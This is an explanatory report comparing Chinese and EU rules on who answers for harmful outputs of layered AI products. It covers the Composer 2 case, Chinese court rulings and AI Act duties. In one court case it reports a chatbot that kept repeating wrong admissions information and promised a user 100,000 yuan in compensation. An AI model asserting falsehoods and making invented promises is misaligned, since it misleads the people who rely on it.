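# Who answers for a harmful AI output when several companies made it: China, the European Union, Brazil and the United States compared

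## The layers of an AI product and the kinds of responsibility

Several companies often contribute to one AI product. One company trains a general-purpose model, a second trains it further for a particular job, a third runs it on its own computers, and a fourth sells the result under its own name. A social network may then spread what the product generates. When an output harms someone, for example by showing them in a fabricated sexual image or giving them the wrong dose of a medicine, the law has to settle who should have taken precautions and who must compensate the person harmed. China, the European Union, Brazil and the United States differ in how they settle this and in which layer of the product they address first.

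Cars, like AI products, come out of long supply chains. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) found many parallels between AI and other digital technologies, but also some differences that bear on liability. AI models are novel, complex and quick to change, so it is hard to standardise them or even to specify precisely what they do. A single model can also end up in a very wide range of products. The firm facing the customer is usually the easiest for an injured person to find, but Brown adds that this firm, perhaps a small business, may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

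### From base developer to user

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, images or code. The *base developer* is the organisation that trains and releases a *base model*, a general-purpose model on which others build products. A *fine-tuner*, called a "downstream modifier" in EU documents, trains an existing model further, which changes its behaviour. A *weight repository*, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores and distributes model files. An *inference host* runs a trained model (a process called inference) on its own computers and returns the outputs to customers. The *application provider* is the company whose product the user deals with. A *platform* is a service, such as a social network, where people publish and spread outputs. The *user* makes the request.

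Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of the non-profit's April 2024 workshop with the software site GitHub, contains a similar map. It has a single layer of "hosting services", whereas the list above separates repositories from inference hosts. The separation matters for responsibility because a company that runs the model can monitor its use much as an application provider can, while the operator of a site that only distributes files doesn't see what people make with them.

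| Layer | What it can see | What it can change | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its training data and test results; later use only if it runs the model itself | The model before release, and later versions; not copies that others have downloaded | Subscriptions and paid access to its own service; sometimes licence fees |
| Fine-tuner | The data it adds and its own tests; seldom the base model's training data | The model's behaviour, including its safeguards | Product sales or fees for custom work; a hobbyist may earn nothing |
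| Weight repository | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts and download counts | Which files stay available, and on what terms | Subscriptions, paid storage and computing |
| Inference host | Requests and outputs, within the limits of its contracts and privacy law | Which models it runs, for whom, and behind which filters | Fees for use |
| Application provider | How people use the product, and their complaints | The choice of model, its instructions, the filters and warnings around it | Sales, subscriptions or advertising |
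| Platform | Posts, their spread and users' reports; seldom which model made them | Removal, ranking, labels and accounts | Mostly advertising |
| User | The request, the output and the purpose behind it | What to ask for, and whether to publish or act on the answer | Usually nothing |

The table describes roles, and one company may fill several of them. Partnership on AI stresses that the chain is not linear, since fine-tuning is optional and some steps run in parallel or repeat. Companies that offer closed models increasingly handle every step themselves, from computing to the finished product. This makes it easier to identify a responsible party, but it also concentrates control and limits what outsiders can see. Where many companies take part, each has its own incentives and only partial knowledge, and Partnership on AI warns that some responsibilities can end up with no one.

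### Fine-tuning, adapters and public weights

Training a base model from scratch takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers or pictures in one artist's style. This further training can change every weight in the model. The resulting model can be safer or less safe than the original, depending on what the fine-tuner intends and how well it does the work.

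A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter achieves a similar effect with a small add-on file. The fine-tuner leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a compact correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. A table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds about 16.8 million numbers. To adapt it, the fine-tuner trains two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, *BA*, is the same size as *W*, and the software uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W* when the model runs. The two thin tables together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*, which is why hobbyists can afford to train adapters and can easily share them.

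An adapter works only when someone combines it with the base model. That person or company may be an inference host or a user at home, neither of whom trained anything. A product can therefore contain the base developer's unaltered weights even though the base developer never tested how the product behaves.

How much a base developer can do about this depends on how it releases the model. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's own service, typically an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another), the developer is also the inference host. It can see requests, refuse them, suspend accounts, and fix a fault for every customer at once. Partnership on AI cautions that such closed models can still be misused, since customers can word their requests to get around the safeguards and in some cases can fine-tune the model through the service. However,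 the developer has more direct ways to notice misuse and respond quickly.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, whatever its licence says. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and if it publishes a better version, nobody has to install it. The licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, and many open-weight models run on fairly inexpensive hardware. Most of the difficulty in dividing responsibility comes from this loss of control, which the developer chooses when it publishes the weights.

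Public weights do not make a model transparent either. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Kimi K2.5*, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists weights that anyone can download and a code page without any training code. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says that the data and development history behind open-weight releases can remain opaque. A fine-tuner who downloads such a model has all of its weights but may still be unable to find out where a particular behavior came from.

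### Composer 2, a product in layers

Kimi K2.5 is also the base of a widely used commercial product. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software, without naming the base model in its announcement. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who posts as Fynn intercepted traffic between the Cursor program and its servers within hours of the launch and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving it out had been a mistake. Rush's post on Cursor's site, *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 as the open base model.

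Moonshot was thus the base developer, and Cursor was both the fine-tuner and the application provider. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others, was the inference host. Moonshot's statement of 20 March described Cursor's access to the model through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced on a software developer's blog, Willison 2026). Fireworks AI says it supplied the computing on which the model ran during training, and that Cursor's training shared this capacity with its live product. This chain has no platform, because the output goes into a programmer's files and not onto a public feed.

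Cursor changed the model a good deal. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor first continued the original training on a large body of data, most of it code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This second phase updated all of the model's roughly one trillion parameters, not just a small adapter. VentureBeat reported that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, put the base model's share of the total computing at roughly a quarter.

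This share of the computing is a poor basis for dividing responsibility, because it is a poor guide to how much each company's work contributed to a harm. On Cursor's in-house test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, which suggests that the product's ability comes largely from Cursor's fine-tuning. On a public test of programming in several languages, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives 73.7 for Composer 2. It gives two scores for the base model, 65.1 in Cursor's own set-up and 73.0 as reported by the model's developer. On that test, fine-tuning seems to have added much less. If Composer 2 wrote a faulty line of code that caused a loss, neither the computing share nor the scores would establish whose work the fault came from.

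An injured person also has to know that a base developer exists before bringing a claim against it. Cursor's customers learned about Moonshot because of what Fynn called "probably an oversight". The previous version of Composer had blocked that kind of interception.

Moonshot's licence addresses this only in part. According to Willison, a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or brings in more than 20 million dollars a month, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in the product. A company below both thresholds need not mention the model. The rest of the text follows the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence that provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability. That exclusion is an arrangement between the developer and its licensees, and each country's law determines whether it has any effect on an outsider whom the software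 injures.

Cursor used a host, although it could have run the public weights itself. In the same month Willison noted that one enthusiast had Kimi K2.5 running on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory, and that another had reached about 1.7 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word) on a machine with 128 gigabytes. That is very slow, but it removes the inference host from the chain, and the host is the only company that could have monitored the requests. Large commercial users will generally want a host, and they have many to choose from. NVIDIA, the chip company, also offers Kimi K2.5 as a trial service, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model.

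Base developers can still earn money from models whose weights they give away, and doing so can restore some of the contact with users that a public release gives up. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access to its own service, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out to Scientific American. The licence for a later model, Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, also requires a company that sells access to models as a service to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months. A month later, Moonshot was in early talks seeking up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A developer with such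 contracts knows who its largest hosts are and could write safety conditions into the terms, although it still cannot control someone who downloads the file and ignores the licence.

The layers can also merge. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November that the product is now called Grok Build. The successor model, Composer 2.5, is still built on Kimi K2.5, but Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If that model takes over, one corporate group will be both base developer and application provider, and a customer with a complaint will have no Chinese supplier to look for.

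### Duties before harm and compensation after it

The law places two main kinds of obligation on companies at these layers. A *regulatory duty* is owed to the state before any harm occurs, and a regulator enforces it. Typical examples are duties to test a model, label its output or keep records. A company can be fined for breaching such a duty even if nobody has been harmed. *Civil liability* is an obligation to compensate an injured person after harm occurs. The injured person normally has to bring the claim, and the money goes to them rather than to the state.

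A country can place regulatory duties on one layer and civil liability on another. For example, it might require the application provider to test the product but let an injured person claim compensation from the base developer. Complying with a regulatory duty does not necessarily protect a company from a civil claim, because a court may expect more than the regulator's minimum.

Civil liability comes in two forms. Under *fault liability*, also called negligence, only those who failed to take reasonable care have to pay. Under *strict liability*, the injured person does not have to prove fault, but usually has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Suppose a kettle bursts and scalds its owner. Under fault liability, the owner has to show what the manufacturer did carelessly, for instance that it skipped a pressure test a careful manufacturer would have run. Under strict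 liability, the owner has to show only that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, however careful the manufacturer was. To prove carelessness in a layered AI product, the injured person has to know what happened inside several companies. Strict liability removes that burden, but the injured person still has to establish what counts as a defect in a model and in which layer the defect arose.

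Several companies may be liable for the same loss. Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person may recover the whole loss from any one of them. The company that pays can then claim *contribution* from the other liable companies, so that each bears its proper share if they can all pay.

Suppose the loss is 100 and a court holds a fine-tuner liable for 50, an inference host for 30 and an application provider for 20. The fine-tuner is insolvent. If each party owes only its own share, the injured person collects 30 from the host and 20 from the application provider, and goes without the fine-tuner's 50. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can demand all 100 from the application provider, which recovers the host's 30 but nothing from the fine-tuner. Some contribution rules leave the fine-tuner's 50 with the party that paid. Others divide it among the solvent parties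 in proportion to their shares, here 30 to 20, so the host bears a further 30 and the application provider a further 20.

| Who finally bears the loss of 100 | Each party owes only its share | Joint and several; the payer absorbs the gap | Joint and several; the solvent parties divide the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured person | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner (insolvent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference host | 30 | 30 | 60 |
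| Application provider | 20 | 70 | 40 |

An injured person may be unable to collect a party's share of the damages because that party is insolvent. The same happens when a fine-tuner uploads an adapter under a false name or lives where a judgment can't be enforced. Joint and several liability shifts the unpaid share from the injured person to whichever companies are solvent and can be made to pay. This protects victims well, but it can make a company pay far more than its own part in the harm would justify.

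### Two running cases

Two invented cases show how the legal systems differ. Partnership on AI distinguishes intentional misuse from reckless use, which stems from misguided or uninformed actions, and argues that policies should address both. Case A is a misuse, while in case B nobody wants the harm.

*Case A.* A developer trains an image model and publishes its weights. A second party, working alone, fine-tunes the model to produce realistic sexual images and uploads the resulting adapter to a weight repository. An inference host combines the adapter with the base model and offers the result on its own website, which makes it the application provider too. A user supplies photographs of a real woman, an adult who has not consented, and obtains a sexual image of her. The user posts it on a social platform, where others see and share it before she finds out. The case does not specify how much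 the repository, the host and the platform knew, because some rules depend on that knowledge.

Partnership on AI lists measures for each layer to take against images of this kind. The base developer can screen its training data, and both it and the fine-tuner can build in content filters. Hosting services can enforce rules against models tailored to making such images, application providers can add detection and a way for people to report abuse, and platforms can limit the spread. Which of these can help depends on the incident. For example, a base developer's filter is of little use once a fine-tuner has trained it away.

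*Case B.* A software firm sells a health chatbot to the public. The firm did not train the model. It took an open-weight language model that another company had fine-tuned on medical texts, added its own instructions and interface, and pays an inference host to run it. A patient asks the chatbot how much of a prescribed medicine to take. The chatbot gives a dose well above the safe one. The patient takes it and suffers a lasting injury.

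Brown describes a medical supply chain in which a developer builds a tool that looks for signs of cancer in lung X-rays, buys a voice-recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate their comments, and supplies the tool to a hospital. Doctors there can question a result before it reaches the patient, whereas in case B the patient reads the answer alone. The wrong figure in case B may come from the base model's original training, the medical fine-tuning or the firm's own instructions. The firm is the only company the patient has heard of, but it has no access to the data behind the base model.

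## China: the service offered to the public answers first

Chinese regulators look first to the company that offers a generative AI service to the public, even if another company trained the model. The company offering the service receives each request and returns each output, so it can filter both, label outputs, suspend users, and quickly stop producing a type of content after a complaint. It is also the easiest for regulators to find, since the base model's developer may be abroad or may have published the weights openly.

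China also has an industrial reason for making the public-facing service answer first. In the official questions and answers on the 2023 rules (*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, local copy from the Fushun Public Security Bureau), officials name false information, privacy violations and bias as problems, but they also want the technology to develop. A Hangzhou court took a similar view in the Ultraman copyright case, discussed below. According to the law firm CMS, the court favoured leniency towards collecting data and training models, and strictness towards generating and using content.

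### The 2023 Interim Measures

Seven government bodies issued China's main rules in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an American database of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation of them, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules define a "provider" as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a content-generating service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. The term therefore covers application providers and inference hosts that sell to the public. A base developer is a provider if it runs its own chatbot or API, but not merely because it trained a model.

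Article 2 excludes companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The April 2023 draft was broader. The law firm Han Kun's comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the drafters removed "developing" from the scope clause. Three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金, wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the exclusion greatly reduced the compliance burden at the development stage and reassured companies that wanted to use AI only internally.

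Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". Chinese internet law distinguishes those who create content from those who carry it, and this article puts the AI service among the creators. A provider therefore cannot excuse itself to the regulator by saying that a user wrote the prompt or that another company trained the model. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. If users break the law, the provider must warn them, limit their functions or end their service, and it must keep records.

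Some of these duties are hard to meet for a company that did not train its model. It can filter outputs, but it may be unable to retrain a model that it reaches through someone else's API. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, and Article 19 lets inspectors demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. A firm that builds on downloaded weights may not have that information, as the Kimi K2.5 release showed, and the Measures give it no right to get it from the base developer.

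Penalties come mainly from China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. They can also have a non-compliant foreign service blocked. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a national enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

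### Deep synthesis and labelling, layer by layer

An earlier set of rules, in force since January 2023, applies further up the supply chain. It covers "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for technology that generates or edits text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) imposes duties on both deep synthesis services and their "technical supporters", meaning organisations and individuals that provide technical support for those services.

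The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a technical standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are hidden in the file's data for software to read.

| Layer | Deep synthesis rules | Labelling rules |
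|---|---|---|
| Technical supporter | Manage training data, review algorithms, assess the security of face and voice tools, file where required | No separate labelling duty |
| Service provider | The same duties, plus checks on users' identity, inputs and outputs | Add explicit and implicit labels |
| App store | Check security assessments and filings before listing an app; suspend or remove offenders | Ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling |
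| Social platform | No separate duties unless it also provides a synthesis service | Look for labels and tell viewers that content is, may be or appears to be AI-generated |
| User | Register under a real identity; make no prohibited content | Declare AI-generated content when posting it; leave labels intact |

Technical supporters share some duties with service providers. For example, if either supplies a function for editing faces or voices, it must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice will be edited and obtain that person's separate consent. A prompt is a weak safeguard against a user who means harm. The required security assessment could do more because it takes place before anyone uses the tool.

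Both technical supporters and service providers must also file their algorithms if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to an overview of Chinese AI law by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A company that supplies a model to a particular service under contract is clearly a technical supporter. It is less clear whether the term covers someone who publishes weights and has no dealings with the services that later use them.

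The labelling rules still apply to an output after it leaves the service. A platform first checks the file's hidden data. If that data identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If it doesn't, but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. Without a declaration, the platform marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated if it detects a label or other traces of generation. A provider may supply a copy without an explicit label at a user's request, but it must first make the user responsible for labelling and must keep a log for at least six months. These checks depend heavily on the service having added labels. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can produce files without any, and the platform can then rely only on its own detection.

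### Whether a service must use a filed base model

A provider whose service can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. For a time, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the accompanying technical guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, also required a service built on a third party's base model to use one that had been filed. This gave base-model developers a strong reason to file, since public-facing services that followed the guidance could not use an unfiled model.

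The current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, has no such clause. A May 2024 draft, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already omitted it from the model requirements. The final standard recommends that services disclose which base model they use, but its assessment method treats this as optional.

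Using a filed base model still makes it easier to launch a service. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, describes a lighter procedure called registration. Services that directly call a filed model, through an API or otherwise, can register without submitting a security assessment report. Other public-facing services of the relevant kind must go through the full filing. A company that fine-tunes a filed model appears to need the full filing too, since it no longer offers the model that the authorities examined.

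Many companies take the lighter route. By 28 February 2026 the authorities had accepted 796 filings and 481 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Live products must display the model's name and the filing or registration number, so a customer in China may learn more about the model behind a product than Cursor's customers did when Composer 2 launched.

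Subsidies also encourage developers to file their model services with the national regulator. Under Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, organisations in the district can recover up to half the cost of using a model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, but only if the model service is on file. These incentives matter to a base developer that wants Chinese commercial customers, but they have little influence on a foreign laboratory or a hobbyist who uploads weights and earns nothing from their use.

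The standard can also affect base developers through their customers. Service providers must show that at least 90 per cent of sampled outputs are free of 31 listed risks, and the test applies to the model's outputs before any outside filtering. A company whose model fails therefore has to improve it or choose a better one, which gives base developers a reason to compete on safety. The standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger.

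It is unclear how much this helps the victims of harmful outputs. The reference test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of 17 political, social and discrimination risks, but it needs only 20 on the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. In a bank with those minimum numbers, one question in a hundred concerns likeness, so a model could fail every such question and lose only about one of the ten percentage points the standard allows it to lose. However, the 17 risks include obscenity, and a separate test requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. In the introduction to its translation, CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid development in the Chinese industry.

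### How the courts assess fault

Article 9 makes a provider answerable to the regulator for its outputs, but not automatically liable to everyone they harm. In the civil cases, courts have mostly asked whether the provider took reasonable care.

In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, Shanghai Xinchuanghua, which held the rights to the Japanese superhero, sued the website operator Hangzhou Shuimu for 300,000 yuan. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to the site, used them to train LoRA adapters on one of its base models, and published the adapters. Others could then combine an adapter with a base model to generate new pictures of the character. Hangzhou Shuimu replied that it had only integrated open-source models and that its users had supplied the pictures.

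The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the operator had not infringed copyright directly but had contributed to its users' infringement. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, the court held that an AI platform has no general duty to review everything users upload and is liable only if it is at fault. But this operator earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. Ultraman was famous, and the infringing pictures were easy to see on the home page and in its categories. The adapter reproduced the character reliably, unlike ordinary image generation, which is unpredictable, so the operator should have foreseen what users would do with it. The operator's terms said that it would not review uploads, but it was able to block the material and introduce checks after the lawsuit began.

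The court also compared the operator with the supplier of the open-source model. The supplier provides a general algorithm, while the operator adapts it to a particular use, deals with the customers and profits from the results. The court therefore expected more knowledge and care from the operator. This reasoning is the clearest judicial argument for the Chinese approach, although the model's supplier was not a defendant and the court did not rule on its liability. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the court did not say how to divide liability among the platform, the tool's developer, the suppliers of training data and the users.

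The operator had to pay 30,000 yuan, about 4,200 dollars, and delete the infringing images and adapters. The first judgment came on 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld it on 30 December 2024, and the Internet Court publicised the case on 10 February 2025, so accounts of the case give different dates.

A Shanghai court reached the opposite result for the platform in a case about Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the Jinshan District People's Court ruling to 3 November 2025 but gives no figure for damages. The court held the user liable for direct infringement. It did not hold the platform liable, because the platform had a complaint mechanism and terms of use that protected intellectual property, and there was no evidence that it was at fault.

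Users initiated the infringement in both cases. The results differed because the platforms differed in what they should have noticed and what they had done before anyone sued. In Hangzhou, the operator displayed infringing material among its recommendations, disclaimed any review and had no clearly visible channel for complaints. In Shanghai, the platform had basic precautions in place, and nothing showed that it knew or should have known of the infringement.

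The comparison is limited because the Shanghai judgment is not public. According to CMS, the Hangzhou operator also argued that it had a takedown procedure and suitable terms of use. Victims would be poorly served if these measures were always enough, and the Hangzhou reasoning suggests that they are not enough where the infringement is obvious and the platform promotes it.

An earlier Ultraman case was decided on a different theory. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI platform directly liable and awarded 10,000 yuan, reasoning that the platform's system had itself generated the pictures at users' request. Li and colleagues conclude from the three cases that platforms are generally not liable for direct infringement unless they supply infringing training data, control the generation or collude with the user. On that reading, the Guangzhou decision is at the stricter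 end of the range.

In the Hangzhou "hallucination" case, a man asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, it maintained the error, promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains that he lost because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, the company had not used it to express an intention of its own, and the man could not reasonably rely on what it said.

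The court then decided that generative AI is a service rather than a product, because its quality cannot be standardised and inspected as a product's can. It therefore applied fault liability, and said that strict liability would overburden providers and hold back innovation. The court examined three duties of care: to control illegal content, to warn users about the service's limits, and to use industry-standard accuracy measures. The company had displayed warnings, completed its security assessment and filing, and shown evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court counted the filing in the company's favour, which gives providers another reason to complete one.

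Neither side appealed, and the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was already in effect. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, which therefore cannot be right.

An operator can also face prosecution. The January issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists an appeal hearing in what it calls China's first case of an AI service provider being sentenced over pornographic content. This appears to be the Shanghai prosecution of the operators of AlienChat, a companion app. A prison sentence is a far greater deterrent than the few thousand dollars at stake in the copyright cases, and here too the people punished were those who ran the service.

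### No express exemption for open-source developers

A developer that only publishes weights falls under the general exclusion for work not offered to the public as a service. Neither the Interim Measures nor the deep synthesis rules separately exempt open-source developers. A company that also runs a chatbot therefore owes the full set of duties for the chatbot, even if it publishes the weights under an open licence.

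China has no comprehensive AI statute that might settle the point. Model laws that Chinese legal scholars published in 2024 would have reduced the liability of some open-source developers, but these were academic proposals. Merits & Tree reported that in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, was still talking about speeding up work on an AI law. For now, the protection of open-source developers rests on the scope of the Interim Measures and on remarks like those of the Hangzhou court, and a later statute could change both.

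China regulates generative AI services even when the model runs on the user's own device. In July 2026 the authorities announced that seven such services for mobile phones had completed filing. The national standard requires these services to review outputs on the device, keep safety logs and fetch updates when the device is online. Those duties work because a company still controls the software, which is not the case when someone downloads open weights and runs them alone.

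### Cases A and B under Chinese law

In case A, the sexual image of a real woman, most of the duties fall on the inference host, which also runs the website. If it serves the mainland public, it is a provider under the Interim Measures and a deep synthesis service. It should have verified the user's identity, prompted the user to obtain the woman's consent, assessed the security of its face-generating tool, blocked obscene content and labelled the image. Regulators can penalise any failure to do so without waiting for her to sue, and a prosecution is possible.

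She can also claim compensation from the user and probably from the host. The host combined the base model with an adapter made for sexual images, so it could foresee the result much as the Ultraman platform could. China's Civil Code makes an online service jointly and severally liable with a user if it knew or should have known of the user's infringement and failed to take the necessary measures. The same rule applies to the social platform, which would risk liability if it left the image up after a clear complaint. The identity check also gives her a better chance of finding the user.

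The weight repository's liability is less clear. The Ultraman platform had to delete infringing adapters, but it also trained them and generated images with them. A site that just distributes files would probably be liable only if it knew or should have known what the adapter was for, which the adapter's title or sample pictures might make obvious. The fine-tuner, if the victim can identify them, could be liable for helping the user. The base developer has the strongest defence because it published a general image model and offered no service. If the host is abroad and ignores Chinese law, the regulator may only be able to block its website, which would not compensate the victim.

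In case B, the firm that sells the health chatbot is the provider. The national standard requires medical information services to have protection suited to their risks. The hallucination judgment calls for higher technical standards in healthcare and conspicuous warnings where safety is at risk. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would therefore probably not be enough when the chatbot gives a specific dose. The patient would have a good claim if the firm had not tested its answers on dosage or had left out checks that were standard for medical chatbots.

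If the firm took all reasonable precautions and the chatbot still gave the wrong dose, the patient could be left without compensation unless they could prove that the medical fine-tuner or the base developer was at fault. The Interim Measures do not help the patient find out what either did. The law is not settled, however. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers stress that the man in the hallucination case had suffered no actual harm, and they regard the duties owed where someone is injured or dies as an open question. The court also based its classification partly on the definition of a generative AI service in the Interim Measures. Model weights that a company downloads and runs itself do not obviously fit that definition, so it can still be argued that the model is a product and that strict liability applies to its developer.

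## European Union: safety duties divided by role

The EU's AI Act divides safety duties among companies by role. The base developer has duties for the model, the application provider for the product, and a business that uses the product for its own use of it. The Act therefore applies to a developer that only publishes weights, whereas the Chinese rules mostly apply only when a company provides a service.

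The legislators reasoned in the Act's preamble that base developers have a "particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" because many other companies build on their models. To build a model into a product and meet their own legal duties, those companies need to understand what it can and cannot do, and often only the base developer can tell them. But the developer cannot know every way others will use its model, so most duties about a particular use, such as sorting job applications, fall on the companies that build or use a system for that purpose.

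Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses four principles to explain the division of duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A base developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, and can foresee general risks such as disinformation. A hospital that uses the finished system decides which staff work with it and whether anyone checks the results. Teichmann also criticises the arrangement for depending heavily on the quality of the documentation that the base developer passes on.

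### What each layer must do

The Act calls both base developers and application providers "providers". A provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

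Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These duties make a model easier to understand and supervise, but they don't require the provider to make it safe.

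The Act places safety duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or whose capabilities or impact the Commission considers equivalent. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the European Commission (2025) does not accept good safeguards as grounds for avoiding the classification.

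When a developer uploads its model to a weight repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. A foreign developer can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider of both the model and the product.

Under the Act, the application provider counts as the provider of an AI system. If the system interacts with people, the provider must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If the system generates content, the provider must mark the output in a form that software can read. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices, have much heavier duties. They must manage risks, document and log how the system works, make human oversight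 possible, and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

A "deployer" uses an AI system professionally, so someone who uses a chatbot or an image generator privately is not a deployer. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and a deployer of a high-risk system must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

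Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An example of the last case would be a hospital that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking emergency patients. The original provider then loses that role for the system, but it has to supply documentation, explain known failures, and give the new provider technical access for testing. It owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

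### What open-source release removes

Open-source release removes three of the general duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for a developer based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
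| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The legislators gave open models this exemption because such models contribute to research and economic growth, and because their openness already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to ensure. The European Commission adds that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it, as the Kimi K2.5 release showed, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

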